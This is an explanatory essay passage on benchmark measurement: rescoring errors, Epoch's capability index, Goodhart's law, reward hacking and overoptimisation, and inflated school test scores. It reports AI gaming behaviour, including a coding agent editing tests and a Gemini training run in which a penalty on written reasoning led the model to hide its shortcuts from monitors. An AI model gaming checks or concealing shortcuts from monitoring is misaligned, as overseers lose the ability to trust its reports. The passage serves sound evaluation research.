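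Some evaluators change their criteria on purpose, because a fixed test stops being useful as systems improve. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), agents and their evaluators develop together, but the evaluator may change only between set periods. Scores within a period are therefore comparable, but comparing scores from different periods requires rescoring.

### Rescoring can go wrong

Rescoring old runs is a new measurement and can introduce its own errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents that provides a command for regrading old runs. One release changed the criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks without warning that scores were no longer comparable. Regrading four older files changed the verdict on 77 of 800 runs, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and reversed the order of two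 models. On the telecom tasks, the command misread four files and replayed the runs without tools that the simulated customers had used, which lowered the files' scores by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings about individual calls but no error, and still produced a final score.

Even a correct and well-announced fix can change a model's rank. A regrade of the banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A leaderboard that mixes old and new grades in one column compares models under different rules.

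Two systems may also be measured differently on the same benchmark without anyone noticing. Liu found this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran nine models under two scaffolds on a benchmark of airline bookings. The grader started only when a conversation formally ended. The general-purpose scaffold often stopped without a formal ending, so only 51% of its conversations were graded, compared with 98% for the scaffold written for the benchmark. The leaderboard recorded the ungraded conversations as failures. When Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rules, the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and a 13-point gap between the scaffolds disappeared.

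Most of that gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database alone, so it is weak evidence of skill. On tasks that required a change to the database, accuracy rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33. But most of the published gap still came from a difference in how often the grader ran. Liu proposes that leaderboards report the share of runs they graded, name the version of the grader, and publish what changes whenever they regrade. Another easy test is to regrade a run whose result should stay the same, which helped Liu trace the telecom error.

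### Linking different benchmarks

Evaluators sometimes have to replace the whole test. Once models score close to 100% on a benchmark, its scores no longer separate good models from better ones, but every older model may score zero on a benchmark hard enough for today's models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, links such tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It assumes that each model has a single capability number, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope (how sharply scores rise as capability increases). The predicted score is

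score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Far above or below that point, the curve is almost flat, so large differences in capability barely affect the score.

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best fit its whole collection of published and internal results. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula alone doesn't fix the units, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction.

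Suppose four models have taken an old benchmark, a new one or both, and the two anchor models are among them. The figures are invented:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower anchor | 50.0% | Not tested | 130 (fixed) |
| Upper anchor | 88.1% | 26.9% | 150 (fixed) |
| Model X | 95.3% | 50.0% | 160 |
| Model Y | Not tested | 73.1% | 170 |

1. The lower anchor scores 50% on the old benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 130.
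2. The upper anchor scores 88.1%, and σ(2) is 0.881. Its slope times 20 must therefore equal 2, which makes the slope 0.1.
3. Model X scores 95.3% on the old benchmark, and σ(3) is 0.953. Its capability is 3 / 0.1 = 30 points above the difficulty, or 160.
4. Model X scores 50% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 160. The upper anchor's 26.9%, which is σ(−1), then gives a slope of 0.1 here too.
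5. Model Y scores 73.1% on the new benchmark, which is σ(1), so its capability is 170.

The chain puts Model Y and the lower anchor 40 points apart, even though they have no test in common. Real scores don't fit the formula exactly, so each link adds some error. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it lists a model. In the data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 153.99, with an uncertainty range of 151.54 to 158.38.

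In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 led the index with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. The top score has since risen to 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page. The page lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 152, which ranks 65th of 248 models, down from second of 148 at its release in November 2025. Epoch refits the entire index with each new result, so a model's score may change slightly even if it has no new results.

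The index keeps the scale continuous while the tests change, but it can't correct flaws in the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks, which can happen, and that a very capable specialised model may get a low score. A single number also makes sense only to the extent that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

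### Rankings and distances

A common objection to scales like this is that they rank models by capability but don't measure the gaps between them. Scales that support only rankings are called ordinal. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in what is measured. The claim that progress is accelerating compares the sizes of gains, so it needs an interval scale.

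The distances on Epoch's scale come from the S-curve. In the example, the curve makes a rise from 50% to 73.1% count as much as a rise from 73.1% to 88.1%. Suppose we replace each capability C with K = 2^((C − 130)/10), so that the four models go from 130, 150, 160 and 170 to 1, 4, 8 and 16. If we adjust the formula to undo this conversion before it computes a score, the predicted results and the ranking stay the same. But the step from the third model to the fourth, which was half as large as the step from the first to the second, is now more than twice as large. We can't determine from benchmark scores alone which set of distances is right.

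Two scales in current use differ in roughly this way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship holds, a steady rise on the index means exponential growth in time horizons. But if time horizons were the true scale of capability, any model that more than doubled its predecessor's horizon would, oddly, be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including that predecessor.

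Epoch AI replies that its scale is linear, so a 10-point jump should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on it. It accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. Treating the scale as linear is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't answer the objection, because someone who preferred the converted scale could say the same about K.

The issue matters because Epoch AI has reported that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. Sceptics suspect that the tests are responsible, because many newer benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, where recent models are strongest. The slope in the formula allows for benchmarks that separate models more sharply, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shape, and there is no obvious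 reason why chess puzzles and programming tasks should.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight trends to earlier data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then checked how well each trend predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. It used four measures: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines fitted them best, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML a single straight line fitted best, but only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models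 appeared.

This is a good answer to the objection that the acceleration comes from choosing a convenient trend line. It doesn't settle the objection about distances, because Epoch varied the curve of progress over time but kept the S-curve that converts benchmark scores into capability. A more direct test would be to refit the index with other S-curves, or let the shape differ between benchmarks. If a small change of shape made the acceleration disappear, that would be strong evidence against the acceleration. Even if it survived, sceptics could still doubt that the benchmarks measure capability in general.

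The S-curve formula doesn't automatically produce an acceleration, since WeirdML's index uses the same kind of curve and shows none. Sceptics who think progress was steady despite the near-doubling in measured pace must also hold that a point gained after the change is worth only about half as much as a point gained before it. They need to argue for this, though it may be true. However, Epoch notes that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking of answers makes reinforcement learning easier. The evidence is therefore much better for faster progress on such tasks than for faster progress in general.

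Some claims about speed need only a ranking of the models. If one laboratory took six months to get from the level of GPT-5 to the level of some later model, and another took a year, the first was faster on every scale that keeps the models in the same order, because both covered the same distance. A claim about acceleration needs more than a ranking, because it compares progress over one part of the scale with progress over another, and stretching the scale can change the two parts by different amounts.

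## Why does a score become less trustworthy once it is a target?

Even when a developer tests the old and new systems on the same questions with the same grader, the new score can overstate the improvement, often because the developer worked to raise it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from a 1997 article about auditing in British universities. Neither version explains why the breakdown happens or how bad it will be.

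### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often operate together. The most basic, regressional Goodhart, affects every inexact measure, according to the paper. Such a measure always reflects something besides the goal, so selecting for a high score also selects for that extra part. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, the AI model with the top score on a multiple-choice chemistry test probably knows more chemistry than the others, but it was probably also luckier in its guesses.

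In extremal Goodhart, the measure works in the ordinary range and fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model, which predicts people's preferences, may rate ordinary answers sensibly because its training data contained many like them. But training a language model to score highly on it pushes the language model towards unusual answers, for which the ratings may be little better than guesses. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the change can be sudden.

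Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure by changing something that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between their results on two different tests. Similarly, suppose more capable models tend to lay out their answers neatly, and a grader has come to associate neatness with quality. Training a weak model to be neat will raise its score without making its answers correct.

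In adversarial Goodhart, other parties respond to the measure in ways that serve their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. If customers use a leaderboard to choose AI models, developers have a reason to submit only the best of many private versions. A model can also do this, as when a coding agent rewarded for passing tests edits the tests.

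These mechanisms need different remedies, so it helps to know which one is at work. Adding questions to a test reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but if the grader rewards neatness, more questions will only make the score a more precise measure of neatness.

### How much of a gain to believe

For regressional Goodhart, we can calculate how much of a gain to believe. Suppose a developer tries many changes to a model. For each change, let T be the true gain in the intended capability and G the irrelevant gain, meaning the part of the score gain that has nothing to do with that capability. The score gain is then

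S = T + G.

Assume that T and G are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero, and that T has variance 1 and G has variance v. If a particular change raises the score by s, the expected true gain follows in four steps:

1. T and S vary together only through T, so their covariance is the variance of T, which is 1.
2. T and G are independent, so the variance of S is 1 + v.
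3. For any number b, the covariance of T − bS with S is 1 − b(1 + v). This is zero when b = 1/(1 + v).
4. With normal distributions like these, zero covariance means independence. Learning S therefore doesn't change the expected value of T − bS, which is zero, so the expected value of T must be bs.

The result is

E[T | S = s] = s / (1 + v).

A score gain of 3 implies an expected true gain of 1.5 if the irrelevant gain has variance 1, but only 0.6 if it has variance 4. The higher variance also makes the true gain more uncertain. The chance that a change with this score gain made the model worse rises from about 2% to about 25%.

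The mean of zero represents a developer whose changes do nothing on average. If a developer's changes usually help by some amount m, the estimate should shrink towards m instead of zero. *Embedded Agency* says that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat because anyone who knows the distributions can apply this discount.

People rarely know the variance of G. They can estimate the part due to luck by rerunning the test and seeing how much the score changes. But if a model gained 3 points because it got used to the test's format, it will gain those points on every run. Repeated runs therefore make G look smaller than it is.

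Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a more general version of the formula. They point out that if regressional Goodhart is the only kind present, a higher score always implies a higher expected true value, although the discount makes the expected gain smaller.

### Choosing the best of several variants

Selection can also produce an apparent gain when there is no true gain. Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of a model, all exactly as good as the original. Each variant's measured score differs from its true level by a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Any one variant has only a 5% chance of scoring at least 3.3 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 64%. The highest of the 20 errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant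 will look about 3.7 points better than the original on average.

The apparent gain keeps growing as the developer tests more variants, though more and more slowly:

| Equally good variants tested | Average apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

The mistake is to report the best variant's score as though the developer had tested no others. Nobody cheated, and each measurement was fair by itself.

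Choosing the highest scorer still makes sense if the variants differ in true quality. If that quality also has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest scorer of 20 will look about 5.3 points better than average but will really be about 2.6 points better, so the developer should expect only half of the measured improvement.

### When huge errors are not rare enough

The formula assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes extreme errors very rare. Suppose T and G both have variance 1, and some change raises the score by 10. A true gain of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true gain of zero with an error of 10. Under this assumption, a very high score is therefore good evidence of a large true gain.

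Now suppose huge errors are more common, so that doubling the size of a large error makes it only 16 times less likely. A true gain of zero with an error of 10 is then about 17,000 times as likely as the even split.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens if we keep only candidates who score above a threshold and raise that threshold without limit. It assumes that the errors in the scores are independent of the true value. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If their tail is also sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the expected true value of the remaining candidates falls back to the average of the whole population. This is the "catastrophic" case, because the selection has achieved nothing. If the tail of the errors shrinks fast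 enough, as a normal distribution's does, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

With some heavy-tailed errors, a higher score means a smaller expected true gain. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. In the example with the 16-fold errors, the expected true gain is about 0.2 for a score gain of 20 and 0.1 for a score gain of 40.

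A similar problem can occur near the top of a benchmark scored from 0% to 100%, even though its errors can't be infinitely large. Suppose one candidate model in a thousand gets a perfect score by exploiting a bug in the grader, while only one in a million does so by solving every problem. Then 99.9% of the perfect scores come from the bug, even though it hardly affects the average score.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly concerned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. During this training, developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. If the reward model has heavy-tailed errors, this penalty may not help. A model could behave as before 99.9% of the time and otherwise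 produce an output with a mistaken reward of 10,000. Its average reward would rise by about 10, but the penalty for such a rare change can be tiny.

It is unclear how often this happens. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and found that their rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, though they could cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have moved the model far from its original behaviour for almost no extra reward.

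Even if errors have light tails, selecting for high scores can fail when the size of the error depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The measure is exact for candidates whose true value is above 1 or below −1, but has normal errors with variance 4 for those in between. Almost all of the very highest scores belong to mediocre candidates with large errors, and the expected true value of top scorers never exceeds 1. Something similar could happen if a grader judged excellent work accurately but was easily fooled by average work that sounded confident.

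### Two formal definitions of reward hacking

Researchers have tried to define reward hacking mathematically, by comparing the proxy reward with the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it can rise while the true reward falls. More exactly, there must be two policies (ways of behaving) A and B such that

proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B).

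Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but not hackable, because the robot can never earn more points by leaving the owner with fewer clean rooms.

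That changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns it 1 point. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time earns it an average of 0.9 points, even though the owner gets an average of 1.9 clean rooms instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if we allow every random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

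Almost every benchmark is hackable by this standard, so the label can't separate good benchmarks from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of policies even if no realistic training process would find them.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking with two conditions. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations and actions that arise under a reference policy, such as typical human driving or the model's behaviour before optimisation. Second, optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

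One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is a shorter total commute, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as people normally do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the self-driving cars to raise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The correlation broke down because human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps like this.

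The two definitions disagree about several common situations. In these invented cases, the proxy is a benchmark score, and the true reward is the intended capability on the same scale:

| Case | Score | Intended capability | Does it show the proxy is hackable (Skalse and colleagues)? | Is it reward hacking (Laidlaw and colleagues)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | 60, then 80 | 50, then 60 | No | No |
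| Capability rises, then partly falls back | 60, 80, then 95 | 50, 60, then 55 | Yes | No |
| Capability ends below its starting point | 60, then 95 | 50, then 40 | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but the score never tracked capability | 60, then 95 | 50, then 40 | Yes | No |
| The model memorises the answers | 60, then 95 | 50, then 50 | No | No |

Laidlaw and colleagues exclude scores that never tracked the goal, because such scores were never reasonable proxies. Someone who trains a system to do the opposite of what they want will get bad results, but few people would call this reward hacking. Their choice of threshold is easier to question. A developer who trains past the peak, so that capability falls from 60 to 55, has lost something to overoptimisation even if the model is still better than at the start.

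The case of memorised answers matters most for judging capability gains. Neither formal definition covers it, because both describe optimisation that makes things worse, and here the intended capability has not fallen. A report of a 35-point gain would still be badly misleading, because a higher benchmark score misleads whenever the capability has not improved.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Their 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but researchers still build on the results. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) in place of human judges. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of the comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion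 parameters.

They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it rates highest. The other method was reinforcement learning, with the proxy's rating as the reward. With either method, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

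Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000, so the formula is more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

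Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues were surprised to find that a larger language model was no more prone to overoptimisation than a small one. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they warn this result may depend on their settings.

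The proxy must have differed from the gold score by more than independent normal errors, because with only those errors the gold score would have kept rising instead of falling. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value, so that answers that exploit the proxy's mistakes also tend to be worse. They also think OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones they tested.

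Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so there is better evidence for the rise and fall than for any particular formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the effect of the amount of preference data, and tries to quantify how much overoptimisation limits achievable performance.

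All of these experiments replaced human judgment with a model, which may have flaws too. In a similar experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a language model could hack even the larger reward model they used as the true reward.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

A measure of bad behaviour can fail in the same way when training pushes it down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning partly to check whether a model is cheating. During the run, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

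*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading it was to count hacking-related terms. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the beginning, it discussed about 89 and took 11 silently. By the end it took 126, discussing about 80 and taking 46 silently. Openly discussed shortcuts would then have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones quadrupled. Anyone who monitored the model by counting those terms would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour was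 getting worse.

This is a clear case of causal Goodhart. Talk about shortcuts was useful evidence because taking a shortcut usually led the model to write about it. The penalty weakened that link by acting directly on the writing. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop in talk. The comparison isn't evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, since models often learn more shortcuts during training anyway. Google cites this case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

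### What optimised scores are still worth

An optimised score can still be useful. When errors are normally distributed and independent, a higher score is always evidence of real improvement, and in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the early stages of optimisation improved the gold score. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. They cite a study that deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

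Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a gain on the proxy guarantees a gain in the true reward. Measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards, and let χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measure how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes. Then

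true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1.8 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.75 standard deviations. If the same rise in the proxy required a larger change in behaviour, with a χ² of 9, the guaranteed gain would be zero, so the true reward might have risen or stayed the same.

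This suggests penalising a system during training for moving too far from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested several such penalties in the traffic simulator, in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and on a language model. Higher numbers are better in each row, and the rows use different units:

| True reward in | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty | Trained on true reward |
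|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in the first two simulations. With a suitable penalty, the same proxies produced more than four-fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the figure was only about a fifth, so an imperfect target can be nearly as good as the real one or much worse.

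The results with penalties are for the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers identified by measuring the true reward. This was easy in a simulator, where they had defined the true reward themselves. Developers of real AI systems can't measure the intended capability directly, so they need evidence from a test that the training did not target.

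## Do gains survive when the questions are replaced?

Education researchers looked for this kind of evidence long before AI developers needed it. Since the 1970s, American officials have increasingly judged schools and teachers by their pupils' test scores, and scores have often risen quickly. To find out whether the pupils had learned more, researchers compared these scores with scores on an audit test, a second test of the same ability that nobody had prepared for. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) cites a warning from 1951, when E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised testing, wrote that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become the real objective of teaching.

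### A school district changes its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, labelled Test C in the study, and then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The scores are grade equivalents, which count school years and tenths of a year ("academic months"). The national midpoint for third-graders tested in spring was 3.7.

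| Year | Test | Maths score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year of use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year of use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year of use | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the district switched tests, then recovered. But on Test C, third-graders in 1990 did about four months worse than those in 1986, so someone who saw only the district's own results could have wrongly concluded that its pupils had fallen behind and caught up. When the researchers scored Test C against national norms as recent as Test B's, the 1990 result was 3.7, which was below the Test B result by six months, as much as the whole recovery.

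Two tests from different publishers never cover exactly the same material, so some of the gap might come from that difference rather than from preparation. The researchers therefore wrote another test with Test B's content but different question formats. They used two other districts that were under no pressure to do well on Test B to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. In the original district, pupils scored seven months lower in maths on the new test than on Test B, and three months lower in reading.

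The evidence that reading scores were inflated was less consistent. Scores on Test B barely recovered after the switch, and by 1990 the median school did about equally well on both commercial tests.

The researchers also gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with new questions of the same kind. In maths, the median pupil was at the 78th percentile both times. New questions made almost no difference, while a different test cost pupils six or seven months. The teachers had apparently prepared them for Test B's style and selection of topics, and not for one set of questions. (Pupils sat the parallel form a few weeks later, so practice may have hidden a small loss.)

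### Meaningful and inflated gains

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, proposed a way to distinguish meaningful gains from inflated ones. As Koretz explains it, a test is a mixture of performance elements, which include everything that affects the score, from knowing fractions to being used to multiple-choice questions. Each element has a test weight, which is how much the score depends on it, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. If the test measures each element accurately, then

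inflation = sum over all elements of (test weight − inference weight) × change in performance.

Suppose fractions and geometry matter equally, but fractions carry 80% of the marks on a test. Teachers move lessons from geometry to fractions, and pupils' scores rise by 20 points in fractions and fall by 10 in geometry. The test score rises by 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 points, but weighting the topics equally gives a gain of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. The other 9 points are inflation, even though the test measured both topics correctly.

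The framework divides test preparation into seven types. Teaching for longer, working harder and teaching better produce real gains, and cheating produces none. The effects of the other three depend on how teachers use them. Reallocation moves effort towards the topics on the test, as in the fractions example, and can be an improvement if those topics deserve more time. Alignment matches lessons to the test's content, and Koretz later treated it as part of reallocation.

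Coaching concentrates on incidental features of the test. In New York, four of the five questions on scientific notation over four years asked which of four numbers, all written with powers of ten, was largest. Pupils could learn to pick the number with the largest exponent, and to break ties by the number in front, without knowing what an exponent was. Such coaching makes pupils look better at the topic than they are.

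An audit test can reveal reallocation only if it covers the neglected topics, and coaching only if its questions look different from those on the original test.

### How much of the gain was real?

Kentucky is a good comparison because its legislature required the state test to follow the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with no consequences for schools. According to Koretz, fourth-grade reading scores rose over two years by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on NAEP. After three years, maths gains were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

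The improvement in Texas students' test scores was partly real. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading gains between 1994 and 1998 were 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test but only 0.13 to 0.15 on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). In maths, fourth-graders improved substantially on NAEP, and by more than the national average, but they improved even more on the state test.

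In an interview for *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?* (Barker, 2019), Koretz said that a number of American studies had found gains "three to six times as large as they should be". This treats the gain on the audit test as the true one. The range shouldn't be used as a standard discount, because the ratio was lower in Texas reading and has no finite value in Kentucky reading, where the gain on NAEP was zero.

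Chicago's results are harder to interpret. In 1996 the city began using the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to decide which pupils could move up a grade and which schools to put on probation. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next, Brian Jacob used earlier trends and changes in the pupil population to predict scores without the policy. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in maths and 0.2 in reading. Scores in comparable Midwestern cities stayed roughly flat.

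Chicago pupils also took a state test that had become much less important to their schools. Over the whole decade they improved about as much on this test as on the Iowa test. But their state scores were already rising before 1996, and the new policy hardly changed that trend. Comparing start and end points therefore suggests that the gains were general, while comparing trends suggests that most of the policy's effect was specific to the Iowa test. Jacob thinks neither conclusion is safe, because the tests differed in content and pupils may have stopped trying on the state test.

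Jacob looked at which kinds of question pupils had improved on. They gained about 7 percentage points on computation and number concepts but only 4.3 on problem-solving. Guessing explained little of this. Jacob argues that better computation is worth having even if it doesn't carry over to other tests. That seems right, provided the school claims an improvement in computation rather than in mathematics as a whole.

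### Lax security or pressure to score well?

The best-known critic of this research, Richard Phelps, blames inflated scores on poor test security. In 1987 a physician, John Cannell, found that elementary pupils in every American state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, argues that almost none of these tests had formal consequences. Schools bought and ran them themselves, and staff could look at the questions in advance. South Carolina sealed the booklets for its graduation exam and brought in outside supervisors, but it took neither precaution with the commercial test whose scores looked inflated.

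Phelps's own statistics give this explanation little support. In a regression on 20 states, security had no detectable effect on inflation (p = 0.61). States with high-stakes tests had somewhat less inflation, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.085). Phelps calls the regression a poor test of the security explanation, because states could choose which of their tests to describe in the security survey. He found that low NAEP scores were the best predictor of inflation, but this is partly a result of how he measured inflation. He subtracted each state's NAEP advantage from its commercial test result, so if all states had reported the same commercial score, those with the lowest NAEP scores would have looked the most inflated.

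Phelps also objects that the 1991 study kept its district and tests secret, so nobody can replicate it, and that pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. The secrecy is a real weakness. The parallel form largely answers the point about effort, since it had no consequences and pupils did about as well on it as on the official test. Phelps replies that if consequences made no difference to effort, perhaps the official test had none either. But Koretz's argument requires only that teachers feel pressure and change their lessons, even if their eight-year-old pupils don't feel it.

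The parallel form also counts against leaked questions as the explanation in that district, because pupils who had memorised the answers should have done worse on new questions. Phelps may still be right about many of Cannell's tests, and in Texas teachers gave the state test to their own pupils. Each explanation is plausible in some places, and they call for different remedies, since sealing the booklets prevents leaks but doesn't stop teachers from building a year of lessons around a predictable test.

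### Contamination, and a training signal with no information

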